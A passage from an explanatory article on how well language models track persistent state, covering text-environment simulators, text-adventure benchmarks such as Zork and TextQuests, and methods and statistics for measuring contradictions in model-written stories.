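and zero is perfect. A predicted state loses points if it makes the action less likely and also if it makes the action too obvious.

Huang and colleagues also made the consistency ratio stricter. The original compares overall success rates, so a failure on one task can cancel out an unexpected success on another. Their pairwise version measures the share of tasks completed in the real environment that the agent also completes on replay. For Qwen3-8B in the WebShop simulator that Yixia Li's team had trained, the original ratio was 0.83 and the pairwise ratio was 0.35. Qwen3-32B completed every task in the TextWorld simulator, but its pairwise ratio was only 0.50, compared with 1 for GPT-5.

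Part of the problem is that a simulator can be too lenient, such as by letting a player through a door that should be locked. A very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, completed none of 200 tasks in the real TextWorld but 85 of them in the simulator. After Huang and colleagues trained the simulator further with their new score, the 85 fell to 19. This training raised Qwen3-8B's pairwise ratio in WebShop from 0.35 to 0.48, though most of the gains in TextWorld were small.

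Judging a state by its consequences makes sense for stories too, but this score covers only the next action. Suppose a simulator mistakenly puts Anna's key back in the box while she is in the garden. If her next action is to smell a rose, the simulator still gets a perfect score. Persistent facts often matter only after many unrelated actions. The score also depends on the reference model, because a model that overlooks a clue will act the same whether or not the clue is there.

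These simulators are evidence against the strongest version of LeCun's claim, that language models cannot predict the outcomes of actions at all. Huang and colleagues let agents in WebShop simulate several actions before choosing one. With the simulator from Yixia Li's team, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 19 to 26 percent and Qwen3-8B's from 14.5 to 24 percent. Some of the gain may come simply from considering several actions. But a language model trained to simulate a text environment can predict the consequences of actions there, often well enough for its simulated action sequences to work in the real environment.

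### Playing Zork and its successors

In a 2023 study by Tsai and colleagues, ChatGPT played Zork I with access to the manual and some examples. It failed to infer and use knowledge about the game's world or to form goals, according to the summary in *High-quality generation of dynamic game content via small language models* (Munk, Valdivia and Burelli, 2026).

*TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 25 text adventures by Infocom, the company that sold Zork. A single game can take a person more than 30 hours. Each model played for up to 500 turns. At each turn, it received the full record of the session, wrote a brief explanation and chose one command. It had no separate notes or mapping tools, but it could return to any earlier point in the game. The researchers measured progress by the share of essential checkpoints a model reached, because the games' own points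 often reward exploration instead.

GPT-5 did best, with average progress of 37.8 percent, followed by Claude Opus 4.1 with 33.9 percent. When the models had Infocom's official hint booklets, these figures rose to 70.0 and 68.0 percent. The hints are graded and often cryptic, and a player still has to work out which hint applies to the current situation. The models had to keep track of the game with or without the booklets, so the large improvement suggests that many of the failures without hints came from not knowing how to solve a puzzle.

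*Playing With AI* (Gerrits, February 2026) reported much lower scores on Zork I alone. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, reached about 75 of the 350 points, and the models averaged less than 10 percent of the total. Gemini 3 did worse than Claude, and ChatGPT 5.2 did worst. Neither detailed instructions nor extended thinking made a visible difference. These results aren't comparable with TextQuests because Gerrits counted points and ended each run when the player died. The study also had only five runs per setting and no human players, so it is unclear how bad 75 points is.

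Specialized methods had not done much better. Jericho is a software interface that lets programs play classic text adventures. Wizwand's leaderboard *Text Adventure Game Playing on Jericho* listed a top Zork I score of 73 in May 2026, for a method called APEX.

### Lost matchbooks and empty mailboxes

Some failures in these studies had little to do with difficult puzzles. In *Zork I*, models in the TextQuests study gave the Studio as the location of a matchbook they had dropped in the Atlantis Room. In *Wishbringer*, most models had trouble getting back down a cliff they had just climbed, although they only had to reverse the directions in their own record. As the record grew, sometimes beyond 100,000 tokens, the models became more likely to repeat old actions instead of planning new ones.

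After taking the leaflet from the mailbox in Zork, ChatGPT 5.2 repeatedly went back, opened the mailbox and found it empty. This is the same mistake as expecting a key to be in Anna's box after she has taken it. The text showing that it had opened the mailbox was still in the context window, but the model failed to use it when choosing an action.

Claude Opus 4.5 made a different kind of mistake. It had to drop its treasures to be light enough to climb a chimney to the house, and then planned to go back for them through a trap door. The door crashed shut behind it, as it had before. Claude had kept track of the state (where the treasures were) but had not predicted the transition (what going through the door would do).

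Gerrits also criticizes Claude for dropping objects to mark its way through a maze, arguing that it could retrace its steps from the record. That seems unfair, because all the rooms in the maze have the same description, so a list of past moves doesn't show whether the player has returned to an earlier room. Gerrits also warned some of the models in their instructions that going south doesn't always undo going north. Dropping objects solves this problem, though in one run Claude mistakenly dropped the lantern, which it later needed in a dark area.

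### A new game, with notes

A custom game shows how quickly the results have changed. In April 2026, the blogger Derek James began testing models on a ten-room dungeon made for the tests, so that no solution could be in their training data. The player needs three keys to get out. The hardest puzzle is a crank that rotates a room two rooms away, and the player must explore to find out what it did.

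In June, James wrote in *Text Adventure Benchmarks Revisited* that models confused the directions of doorways and had great difficulty linking an action to a change they later found elsewhere. Around August, James reported a first complete solution in *claude opus 5 just beat my text based adventure game*. Claude Opus 5 escaped in 76 turns, when the minimum was 48. An earlier model, Claude Fable 5, had worked out the rotating room in two of three trials but had never finished the game.

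A surrounding program gave Claude Opus 5 a map, a log of past actions, a list of hypotheses and a diagram of causes and effects, and required it to review its hypotheses before each action. The model first proposed that the crank turned the entrance hall, but dropped the idea after going to check. It then proposed that the crank opened a lock, and found that this was also wrong. On the way back, it noticed that a passage to the north had opened, and it corrected the diagram.

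This is one success by one model, and James had adjusted the program the night before, so the test can't separate the model's contribution from that of its notes. The models in Gerrits's study could access their previous chats and still repeated old mistakes, so keeping a record of earlier attempts does not guarantee learning. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* reported little evidence that AI systems learned from repeatedly playing the complex board game *Earthborne Rangers*.

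The newest results on unfamiliar games are much better. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small visual games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules by acting. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that these models repeatedly mistook new games for familiar ones such as Tetris and Frogger. In November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed scores of 100 percent for GPT-6.2, 99.1 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.7 percent for Claude Fable 5.2. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.8 percent in October.

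Leading models can thus learn how a small unfamiliar world works by trying things out, which earlier models could not do reliably. The scores for Zork and TextQuests come from those earlier models and probably understate what current models can do. But ARC-AGI-3 uses pictures, and its games are much smaller than an Infocom adventure, so it doesn't test whether a model can keep track of hundreds of turns of prose.

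### What does a win prove?

Complete solutions to Zork are available online, and a model may have learned one during training. While in the maze, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that "the maze in Zork I has a specific solution". Gerrits takes the low scores as a sign that memorized solutions played little part. The scores show that the models didn't use a solution successfully, but they don't rule out that the models were trained on one. James suggests that solutions may be too rare in the training data, or too hard for a model to convert into its own actions.

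A memorized walkthrough is a list of commands that works from a particular starting state. A player who followed it would need no model of the game's world, just as playing tic-tac-toe from the table requires no model of the board. A player who strayed from it, or lost something to Zork's thief, would need to know the current state to find a way back to it. Researchers could therefore learn more by interrupting a player or rearranging the rooms than by recording a win in the original game.

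A win in a new game is better evidence because the model has no published solution to copy. To escape from James's dungeon, Claude Opus 5 had to act on a correct account of what the crank did. But some of that account was in the written diagram, so the win shows that the model and its notes together had a usable world model, not that the model's activations carried the state from one turn to the next.

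A loss is just as hard to interpret, because a player may know where everything is and still lose because it doesn't guess that it has to ring a bell. The simplest tasks are more informative, because a player that can't say where it left the matchbook has lost track of the state, however good it is at puzzles.

Even these tasks are easier than telling a story, because the program corrects the player. When ChatGPT went back to the mailbox in Zork, the game displayed a message that the mailbox was empty. If ChatGPT had been narrating the game, it could have described a second leaflet inside.

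## How can one test for persistent state in a generated story?

No game program corrects a model that is making up a story, so a tester has to work out what is true at each point and check whether later scenes contradict it. The six-scene story below is the kind a model might write, and it contains one mistake. The last four columns give the state after each scene.

| Scene | Event | Coat | Key | Cabinet | Letter |
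|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anna locks a letter in the cabinet and puts its only key in her coat pocket | with Anna | with Anna | locked | in cabinet |
| 2 | She hangs the coat in the hall and starts to cook | in hall | in hall | locked | in cabinet |
| 3 | Her brother Tom puts on the coat and walks to the village | with Tom | with Tom | locked | in cabinet |
| 4 | A neighbor comes in and talks to Anna about the garden | with Tom | with Tom | locked | in cabinet |
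| 5 | Anna unlocks the cabinet with the key and reads the neighbor the letter | with Tom | with Tom and with Anna | unlocked | with Anna |
| 6 | Tom comes home and finds the key in the coat pocket | with Tom | with Tom | unlocked | with Anna |

Scenes 2 to 4 don't mention the key, but it stays in the pocket and moves with the coat. In scene 5, Anna uses the key while Tom is carrying it around the village.

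### When is a conflict a contradiction?

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Stories Evolve*, set out three conditions for WSE-bench, a test in which models continue a story step by step. A scene contradicts the story only if all of them hold:

1. The starting state or an earlier scene states a fact or makes it unavoidable.
2. The new scene establishes something incompatible about the same thing at the same time.
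3. The new scene neither describes nor clearly implies an event that explains the change.

Scene 5 meets all three. If it had opened with Tom coming home and handing Anna the coat, it would not meet the last one.

Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, give a definition in logic. If F is the set of statements that are true in the story, a statement φ in F is a continuity error when

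F without φ ⇒ not φ.

A fuller version of the definition adds readers' background beliefs to F, such as the belief that a key can't be in two places at once. The definition doesn't show which of two conflicting statements is the mistake. If a story says both that Tom had the key in scene 5 and that Anna used it in scene 5, removing either statement leaves a story that implies the removed statement is false. WSE-bench treats the earlier fact as established and places the error in the later scene.

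If the story never mentioned the letter again, readers might feel cheated, but the story would not contradict itself. *Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) defines consistency errors more broadly. Its benchmark, ConStory-Bench, tests stories of about 8,000 to 10,000 words for 19 types of error, including abandoned plot elements, abilities that characters forget to use, and shifts in tone. These three may be real faults, but they reveal little about persistent state, so a tester should count them separately.

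Characters can also lie or be mistaken. If Tom tells a shopkeeper that the key is at the bank, the story establishes only that he said so. The state table should therefore record who makes each claim and treat only the narration as fact. If the narrator is unreliable, the narration may be false too, and the best verdict may be "uncertain", which WSE-bench allows.

Deliberate surprises are harder to handle because the explanation may come later. Suppose that in scene 6 Tom found the pocket empty because Anna had secretly taken the key out before she hung up the coat. Scene 5 would then be a clue. In the story above, Tom finds the key in the pocket, which rules this out. A tester can mark scene 5 provisionally and reconsider it after the last scene, but should keep both verdicts, because a model could also make a mistake and add an explanation later. Junjie Li and colleagues acknowledge that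 their method cannot tell intended surprises from errors.

### Where do the correct facts come from?

The simplest approach is to extract the facts from the story. A person or a model judge (a language model used to find errors in another model's text) goes through the scenes in order and fills in the state table. WSE-bench and ConStory-Bench both take the facts from the generated text, which works for any story. But if the judge misreads the sentence that establishes a fact, its later verdicts about that fact will be wrong too. A model can also score well by stating few facts, since a story that never says where the key is can't contradict itself about the key's location. WSE-bench guards against this by separately measuring how much each story develops.

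Alternatively, researchers can fix the facts before the model starts writing. *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (Ma, Yan and colleagues, 2026) does this with NCP-Bench, a set of 100 interactive stories based on film synopses. Each story comes with a list of opening facts and a set of rules, for example that a betrayal must come after an alliance. Every model starts from the same facts and can't choose easier ones. As the story proceeds, however, a model judge adds new facts from the generated text and marks outdated ones as no longer true, so only the opening facts and the rules are independent of what the model writes.

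The most reliable record is a program that holds the state, as in a text adventure. In *World Agent*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use one in part of their WorldAgent-Benchmark. It computes exactly how a small world changes and compares the result with the model's predictions, without a model judge. Chen, Zhang and colleagues criticize WSE-bench for reconstructing the facts from the model's own narrative and for relying on a model judge for every verdict.

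That criticism is fair, but their solution only partly applies to fiction. The program tracks only what its programmers included, and the models answer it with entries such as "key: with Tom" instead of prose. To check a story, someone still has to translate its sentences into such entries. In the other part of the benchmark, where models turn a narrative into changes to a stored world, Weixing Chen and colleagues also use a model judge to decide whether the required events happened.

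For an ordinary story, a good compromise is to fix a few facts in advance and let the model invent the rest. The tester could require the opening to include a coat, a key and a locked cabinet. A person could then note who moved what, and a short program could use those notes to update the state of the objects. A judge would only have to extract the facts that the model added.

### Reading the finished story

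One can test whether a story contradicts itself, which is what matters most to readers, by reading the finished text. But this test can miss a loss of state, because a model that has lost track of an object, such as a key, may never mention it again.

Judges also overlook more in very long stories. In *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, Wan and Chen (2026) tested stories from an early version of their own writing system. The number of reported errors per 10,000 words fell by about 40 percent when the stories grew from 20,000 to 50,000 words, and again when they grew to 100,000. They attribute the drop to the judge, which can't list every contradiction in such a long text.

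To make stories of different lengths comparable, they insert a marker about 10,000 words before the end. The judge still receives the whole story, but reports a contradiction only if the later of the two conflicting passages comes after the marker. This leaves errors in the earlier chapters uncounted.

### Questioning the model partway

A tester can also pause the story and ask about its state. To keep the questions from influencing the story, the tester makes several copies of the text as it stands after scene 4, asks one question in each copy and then discards the copies. The original continues without any questions. The table gives four questions with their correct answers. The last column gives the answers for a second version of the story, in which Tom takes an umbrella in scene 3 and leaves the coat in the hall.

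| Question after scene 4 | Tom took the coat | Tom took the umbrella |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the key? | With Tom | In the hall |
| Can Anna unlock the cabinet now? | No | Yes |
| Where is the letter? | In the cabinet | In the cabinet |
| What does the letter say? | Not established | Not established |

The question about the letter's content checks whether the model makes up an answer. Asking it in several copies of the conversation would probably produce several different letters, but this wouldn't mean the model had forgotten anything. Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) explain why in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*. They had models choose a secret word for Hangman, copied the conversation partway through, and asked one copy for the word and the others about different words that fitted the clues. Some models confirmed several words, some denied their own word and confirmed another, and some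 denied them all.

They also prove that a model with access only to the visible conversation cannot avoid this. Suppose the clues so far fit both "cat" and "car", and the player guesses "t". The correct reply depends on the secret word, but the conversation is the same either way, so the model's probabilities for each reply are also the same and can't be right for both words. A private note of the word would solve this, but ordinary chat systems discard a model's hidden reasoning between turns. *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (2026) describes the same fault in a guessing game, where an assistant says it has picked a number although none is stored anywhere. A model telling a murder mystery may likewise have no murderer until it names one, so a tester shouldn't treat the murderer's identity as a persistent fact before then.

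As in the experiments with boxes, asking about a fact that the story has established, such as the key's location, may prompt the model to work it out when it would not have done so while writing the next scene. A correct answer after scene 4 therefore doesn't guarantee that scene 5 will be consistent with it. If the model answers correctly in the copy but still writes scene 5 as above, it could work out where the key was but failed to use this when writing, which reading the finished story would not have revealed.

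### Changing one early event

With the umbrella version, the tester can compare two matched stories. People can usually open their own cabinets, so a model that relied on what is typical would answer "yes" in both versions and be right in one. The tester should give credit only when both answers are correct. A model that always gives the same answer then scores zero, and one that guesses at random gets both right in a quarter of the pairs.

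The tester can also let the model write scene 5 in each version. "Anna unlocks the cabinet with the key" contradicts the story if Tom took the coat, but not if he took the umbrella. If the model is about equally likely to write the sentence in both versions, what happened to the coat is not affecting what it writes.

*DTO* (2026) describes a standard format for such pairs, with a premise, an initial event, the original ending, a changed event and an ending edited as little as possible. It is hard to change one event without making later events incoherent. In an example from Prakash and colleagues, someone opens a gate and releases a flood. If the gate stays shut but the flood still comes, the rest of the story makes no sense. The umbrella example avoids this problem because the conversation about the garden in scene 4 fits both versions.

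### Scoring the results

The simplest measure is the number of errors per 10,000 words, which Junjie Li and colleagues call consistency error density. For a story with e errors and w words, it is

CED = e / (w / 10,000).

They average this over all of a model's stories. If the cabinet story has 600 words, its single error gives a density of 16.7, so the measure is erratic for short texts. The measure also depends on what counts as one error. Wan and Chen explain that the published code for ConStory-Bench counts the types of error in a story rather than the individual errors, so three errors of one type count the same as one. Wan and Chen report both counts.

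Answers about the state need a different measure. Suppose the tester asks after scene 4 what has changed since the end of scene 1. Two entries in the table have changed, since the coat and the key are now with Tom. The model answers that the coat is with Tom, the key is in the hall and the letter is with the neighbor. If H is the number of its entries that are exactly right, then

precision = H / (number of changes the model reports) = 1/3,

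recall = H / (number of real changes) = 1/2.

Weixing Chen and colleagues combine precision and recall into an F1 score, which is 2H divided by the sum of reported and real changes, where H is the number of changes reported correctly. In this example, it is 2/5, or 0.4. They count only changes, so a model that always reports no change scores zero. The score also penalizes a model that loses a fact which should have persisted, because reporting a change that didn't happen lowers precision.

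### A survival curve for ten stories

Errors per 10,000 words don't show how long a story stays consistent. For this, testers use the survival rate, the share of stories that have reached a given scene without a contradiction. Suppose a model writes ten stories from the same opening, each with six planned scenes:

- Four contradict themselves, two of them in scene 3, one in scene 5 (the cabinet story) and one in scene 6.
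- Three break off without a contradiction, one after scene 2 and two after scene 4.
- Three reach the end without a contradiction.

The stories that break off are a problem. Counting them as successes gives a survival rate of 60 percent, and counting them as failures gives 30 percent. Yuqi Chen and colleagues use the Kaplan–Meier estimate, a standard method in medical studies, where some patients leave before the study ends. Let Yₖ be the number of stories that reach scene k with no earlier contradiction, and Dₖ the number of these whose first contradiction is in scene k. The estimated survival rate at scene t is the product

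S(t) = (1 − D₁/Y₁) × (1 − D₂/Y₂) × … × (1 − Dₜ/Yₜ).

| Scene | Stories still observed (Y) | First contradictions (D) | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 | 2 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 7 | 0 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 6 | 4 | 1 | 0.47 |

In scene 5, for example, one of the five remaining stories fails, so the rate falls from 0.78 to 0.78 × 4/5 = 0.62. A story that breaks off is counted only in the scenes it reaches. Plotting the last column against the scene number gives the survival curve. The curve is very uncertain because it is based on only ten stories, and its final value of 0.47 has a standard error of about 0.19.

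WSE-bench's overall score is the survival rate averaged over all planned steps, which is 77 out of 100 here. If every story has failed or stopped before the last step, the main version of the score uses the last survival rate for the remaining steps. A stricter version counts those steps as zero, so that a model can't score well just because its stories stop early.

The estimate assumes that the stories that broke off would have done about as well as those that continued. That assumption would be wrong if a model tended to break off when its plot became confused. The curve also ignores everything after a story's first contradiction. This is reasonable for the cabinet story, because after scene 5 the key no longer has a single correct location.

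### How often is the judge wrong?

All of these measures except the comparison with a program require a judge to recognize contradictions. Junjie Li and colleagues use a model judge called ConStory-Checker, which runs on OpenAI's o4-mini. It picks out suspicious passages, compares them in pairs, and supports each verdict with quotations and an explanation. To test it, they had another model write 200 stories containing 1,000 deliberate errors, with 200 errors in each of five categories.

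ConStory-Checker flagged 622 errors, and 550 of them were planted errors. Its precision (the share of its reports that were correct) was 0.884, and its recall (the share of planted errors it found) was 0.550. It found 62.5 percent of the errors in factual details but only 35 percent of those in narrative style.

Two professional web novelists did much worse on the same stories. The study gives their recall as 0.171, although its breakdown by category averages 0.139. This is weak evidence that model judges outperform careful readers, because the novelists may well have been hurrying. They earned a dollar per story and finished all 200 within two days.

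People did better in the tests by Ahuja and colleagues. To plant an error, the team kept the first act of a human-written story and joined it to later acts that a model had rewritten as if one early fact were reversed. People checked the results and accepted about 70 percent as real errors. On stories averaging 731 words, English students could tell flawed stories from intact ones 76 percent of the time, the same as the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The students raised fewer false alarms than the best models but missed more errors. On stories averaging 2,703 words, the best model was right only 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better.

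The models raised false alarms about characters who were bluffing and about magic that is normal in a fairy tale, both of which a definition of contradiction has to exclude. They also miscounted how many characters were still alive.

False alarms distort survival curves especially badly because a single one ends a story's run. If a judge wrongly flags 2 percent of consistent scenes, a perfect writer would appear to survive 20 scenes only 67 percent of the time (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67). Ma and colleagues therefore have the judge check every suspected conflict a second time before the story ends. Experts who reviewed 100 of their results disputed only four of the factual conflicts.

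The choice of judge still matters. Ma and colleagues had three judges assess the same narrator model on their 100 stories. The judges agreed closely on factual conflicts, finding them in 60, 64 and 67 percent of the stories. But two of the judges found no conflicts of any kind in five stories, while the strictest found at least one in every story.

In WSE-bench, three judges vote on each scene. On a sample of 120 stories, their majority verdict agreed with human readers 85.7 percent of the time.

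### Correcting a raw count

A judge's known error rates can be used to estimate how many errors there really are. If a judge flags E errors, about E × precision of them are real, and these are only the fraction that the judge finds. So

estimated errors = E × precision / recall.

For ConStory-Checker, the factor is 0.884 / 0.550 = 1.61. If it flags ten errors in a set of stories, about nine are real, and the stories contain about 16 real errors in total.

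This assumes that the judge finds natural errors as easily as planted ones, which nobody has shown. A model told to plant an error may make it more obvious than one that arises by accident. Some planted errors may also not be real errors, as Ahuja and colleagues found with theirs, and a judge that rightly ignored these would appear to have lower recall than it has.

The correction also assumes that precision stays the same, although precision depends on how many errors there are to find. The test stories had five planted errors each, and ConStory-Checker raised 72 false alarms in 200 stories, or 0.36 per story. If it raises false alarms at the same rate in ordinary stories, it is better to subtract them first:

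estimated errors = (E − expected false alarms) / recall.

If the ten flagged errors came from ten stories, about 3.6 would be false alarms, and the estimate would be 6.4 / 0.550, or about 12 errors instead of 16. Neither method is reliable for very consistent writers. The best model on ConStory-Bench averaged only 0.09 flagged errors per story, which is lower than the false alarm rate in the test stories, so the second formula would estimate a negative number of errors. Evidently, either the false alarm rate differs between the two sets of stories, or some of the supposed false alarms were real errors that nobody had planted.

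If the judge gives only a yes-or-no verdict on each story, a different formula applies. Let p be the share of stories that it flags, q₁ the share of flawed stories that it correctly flags, and q₀ the share of consistent stories that it correctly passes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the estimate

true share of flawed stories = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

The ConStory-Checker test can't be used to estimate q₀ because it had no error-free stories. Ahuja and colleagues included unaltered stories, and one of their judges flagged 14 percent of them, so q₀ is 0.86 if those stories had no errors. That judge's overall accuracy of 74 percent then implies that q₁ is 0.62. If the judge flagged 40 percent of a new set of stories, the estimated share with errors would be 0.26 / 0.48, or 54 percent.

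*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that applying the same judge error rates to two models can make the worse one look better. The denominator q₀ + q₁ − 1 measures how well a judge separates right from wrong, with 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. For a model judge marking answers to biology questions, this value was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. In Fiedler's biology tests, a shared correction gave the wrong sign for the difference between the two models, with confidence. The same could happen with stories if one model's contradictions were subtler than another's. The remedy is to have people check a sample of stories from each model and to measure the judge's error rates separately for each.

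## How often do finished stories contradict themselves?

In March 2026, Junjie Li and colleagues published ConStory-Bench results for 33 models and writing systems. GPT-5 with reasoning did best, with 0.113 errors per 10,000 words, or about one every 90,000 words. The weakest models averaged more than 3 per 10,000. These figures depend heavily on the judge and on the kind of story a model writes.

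To build the benchmark, the team collected stories from seven public datasets and had o4-mini turn each one into a prompt for a story of 8,000 to 10,000 words. Of the 2,000 prompts, 751 give only a basic idea, 432 an opening to continue, 422 an outline to expand, and 395 a beginning and an ending to connect. The 19 types of error fall into five categories: timeline and plot, characterization, world-building, factual details, and narrative style.

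Some of the team's examples are clear errors. A man called Dorian has blue eyes, and later he and his twin have "matching emerald eyes". Other examples are doubtful. In one, the narrator lives beneath a ruined opera house and later describes a night when it was full of people, which could be a memory. In another, the narrator has been hitchhiking since "a full decade before the millennium turned" and later says "about six years". The judge took the first phrase to mean ten years of hitchhiking, but it could mean that the narrator started around 1990.

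The table gives results for nine of the models. All nine received the same prompts, but most wrote much less than requested.

| Model | Average words | Errors per story | Errors per 10,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 9,050 | 0.09 | 0.113 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8,929 | 0.37 | 0.520 |
| Qwen3-32B | 6,237 | 0.27 | 0.537 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 3,724 | 0.15 | 0.541 |
| Grok 4 | 2,765 | 0.19 | 0.670 |
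| GPT-4o | 1,241 | 0.09 | 0.711 |
| Kimi K2 (September 2025) | 3,227 | 0.34 | 1.300 |
| MiniMax-M1 | 1,442 | 0.38 | 3.447 |
| LongAlign-13B | 1,624 | 0.20 | 3.664 |

GPT-5 and GPT-4o had the same number of errors per story, but GPT-5's stories were seven times as long. To give credit for length, the team also ranked the models on each prompt by

Q = w / (1 + e),

where w is the number of words and e the number of errors. GPT-5's average rank was 3.05 and GPT-4o's was 17.59. But most stories had no errors at all, so this ranking mainly measures length. LongWriter-Zero, a model trained to write very long texts, ranked above Gemini 2.5 Pro although it had about twice as many errors per word.

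The highest densities in the table are somewhat inflated, because one error in a very short story raises the average a lot. About 90% of LongAlign-13B's stories had fewer than 1,000 words. Dividing its total errors by its total words gives about 1.2 errors per 10,000 words, a third of the published figure. The same calculation hardly changes GPT-5's figure.

The most common errors in most models were in factual details and in timeline and plot. Prompts that gave only a basic idea usually led to more errors than other prompts, but GPT-5 made the most errors when it had to connect a given beginning and ending.

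### Newer models and a different judge

*ConWriter* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used the same judge to test newer models on 20 of the prompts. When stories had to be at least 12,000 words long, GPT-5.4-nano made 0.08 errors per 10,000 words, GPT-5 made 0.20, Qwen3.5-Plus made 0.33 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash made 0.66. GPT-5.4-nano's rate comes from only two errors and GPT-5's from five, so the smaller model may not really be more consistent. GPT-5.4-nano also made no errors in 20 stories of at least 3,000 words. Those stories total about 83,000 words, and a model with a true rate of 0.36 errors per 10,000 words would write that much without an error about one time in twenty.

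Wan and Chen report far more errors. They used 100 of the benchmark's prompts and a target of 10,000 words, but their judge was a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with revised instructions. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote each story in one go, the judge found 6.2 types of error per 10,000 words and 9.3 individual errors. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the figures were 5.4 and 8.0.

Both studies count types of error, and their results for DeepSeek-V4-Flash thus differ by a factor of nine. The model was the same and the stories were of similar length, so the judge and its instructions probably explain most of the difference. Wan and Chen also show that a small change in the instructions can have a large effect. They ran the judge on 20 stories from their own writing system, once without the marker that shows it which part of a story to check and once with every chapter marked. Marking the chapters nearly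 tripled the number of errors the judge reported, and about the same share of those reports were correct. The share of confirmed errors that the judge found rose from about 38 to 91 percent.

Results from a single judge can help rank models, but they don't establish how many contradictions a typical story contains. Neither study tested the strongest models available in 2026.

### Length and position

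Junjie Li and colleagues found that the number of errors grew roughly in proportion to story length. The correlation was 0.97 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and 0.48 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The higher correlation means that DeepSeek's errors followed a straight line more closely, not that they increased faster.

When errors grow in proportion to length, a longer story is more likely to contain one, but the number of errors per word stays the same. If models lost track of more facts as a story grew, that rate should rise, and in the ConWriter study it didn't. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 1.07 errors per 10,000 words at the shortest length, 0.64 at the middle one and 0.66 at the longest. However, judges miss more errors in long texts, which could hide an increase.

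WSE-bench avoids part of this problem because its judges assess each step of a story separately. Yuqi Chen and colleagues found that stopping after 10 steps instead of 20 would have missed 37 percent of the contradictions from their Qwen models and 56 percent of those from their frontier models. If contradictions occurred at a steady rate, about half would fall in the last ten steps, so these results don't show a sharp decline either. Conflicts over identities and relationships tended to come early and contradict the starting facts, while conflicts over the characters' condition and the state of the world more often came later and contradicted something the model itself had written.

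Junjie Li and colleagues also recorded where in a story each fact and its contradiction appeared. For dates and times, the fact appeared, on average, 23 percent of the way through the story and the contradiction 49 percent. For geography, the figures were 20 and 39 percent. The average distance between the two passages was largest for geography, at 31 percent of the story's length, and smallest for shifts in narrative perspective, at 5 percent.

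The team concludes that errors in time and geography call for better long-range memory. That may be right, but two passages picked at random would be 33 percent of a story apart on average, so a gap of 31 percent is not unusually large. The later of the two would also fall 67 percent of the way through on average, well after most of the contradictions here. The contradictions may come earlier because openings state more facts, or because the judge finds more errors in the first half.

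Thirty-one percent of a 9,000-word story is about 2,800 words, and the sentence that established the fact is still in the context window. These errors therefore resemble ChatGPT's return to the empty mailbox, when the model had the information but didn't use it.

### Does the model know it is making a mistake?

For two small Qwen models, the team measured uncertainty at each word with Shannon entropy. If the possible next tokens have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

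H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …).

Entropy measures the model's uncertainty about the next token. It is zero when one token is certain and 1 bit when two are equally likely. In passages with errors, average entropy was 19 percent higher than in the whole text for the 4-billion-parameter model (1.28 against 1.07 bits) and 12 percent higher for the 30-billion-parameter model. The team infers that "the model does not err unknowingly" and suggests using high entropy to trigger extra checks.

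That inference doesn't follow, because entropy measures how many continuations are plausible, not whether they are true. Suppose Anna's key is in her coat pocket and a model is about to write where it is. If the model gives "pocket" and "drawer" a probability of one half each, the entropy is 1 bit and one of the answers is wrong. The entropy is the same if it splits the probability evenly between "pocket" and "coat", which are both right. A model that has retained no information about the key's location could still give "drawer" a probability near 1, with an entropy near zero.

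Another, simpler explanation is that contradictions occur where a story states a name, a number or a place, and many words are possible there even when the story is consistent. A fairer test would compare the errors with correct statements of the same kind. Entropy might still be useful for flagging contradictions, but a difference of 12 to 19 percent between averages suggests that it would often flag consistent text too.

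### Recognizing an incoherent story

A model could also fail to report the contradiction even when its activations contain a sign of it. *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (de Langis, Öncel and colleagues, December 2025) tested for this with 25 pairs of short stories, 18 of them from a psychological study of reading. The two stories in a pair differ only in one passage near the middle. For example, Mary is a vegetarian in one version but not the other, and she later orders a cheeseburger in both.

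The team tested six open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. At the end of the critical sentence, a linear probe distinguished the coherent version from the incoherent one with 80 to 96 percent accuracy. By the end of the story, its accuracy had fallen to between 60 and 82 percent. All the models also gave the critical sentence a lower probability in the incoherent version.

The models' own judgments were less reliable. On a coherence scale from 1 to 7, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters separated the stories most clearly, giving coherent ones 6.5 on average and incoherent ones 4.6. Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters gave both versions 6.6. Two models that reason before they answer were also unreliable, and sometimes flagged harmless details as errors, such as a man exercising before and after his walks.

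The signal may fade as the story goes on, or it may stay beside the critical sentence, where the model could retrieve it but doesn't. The second explanation would fit the experiments with boxes, in which models stored facts beside the words they concerned. A probe at the last word can't distinguish between the two.

The comparison also favors the probe, which was trained on labeled examples and applied at exactly the right sentence. De Langis and colleagues acknowledge that the activations may only show that the sentence was unexpected, not that it was incoherent, and good stories are full of unexpected events. Mary's cheeseburger isn't strictly a contradiction either, since vegetarians sometimes lapse. A model may therefore detect the conflict and still give the story a high rating.

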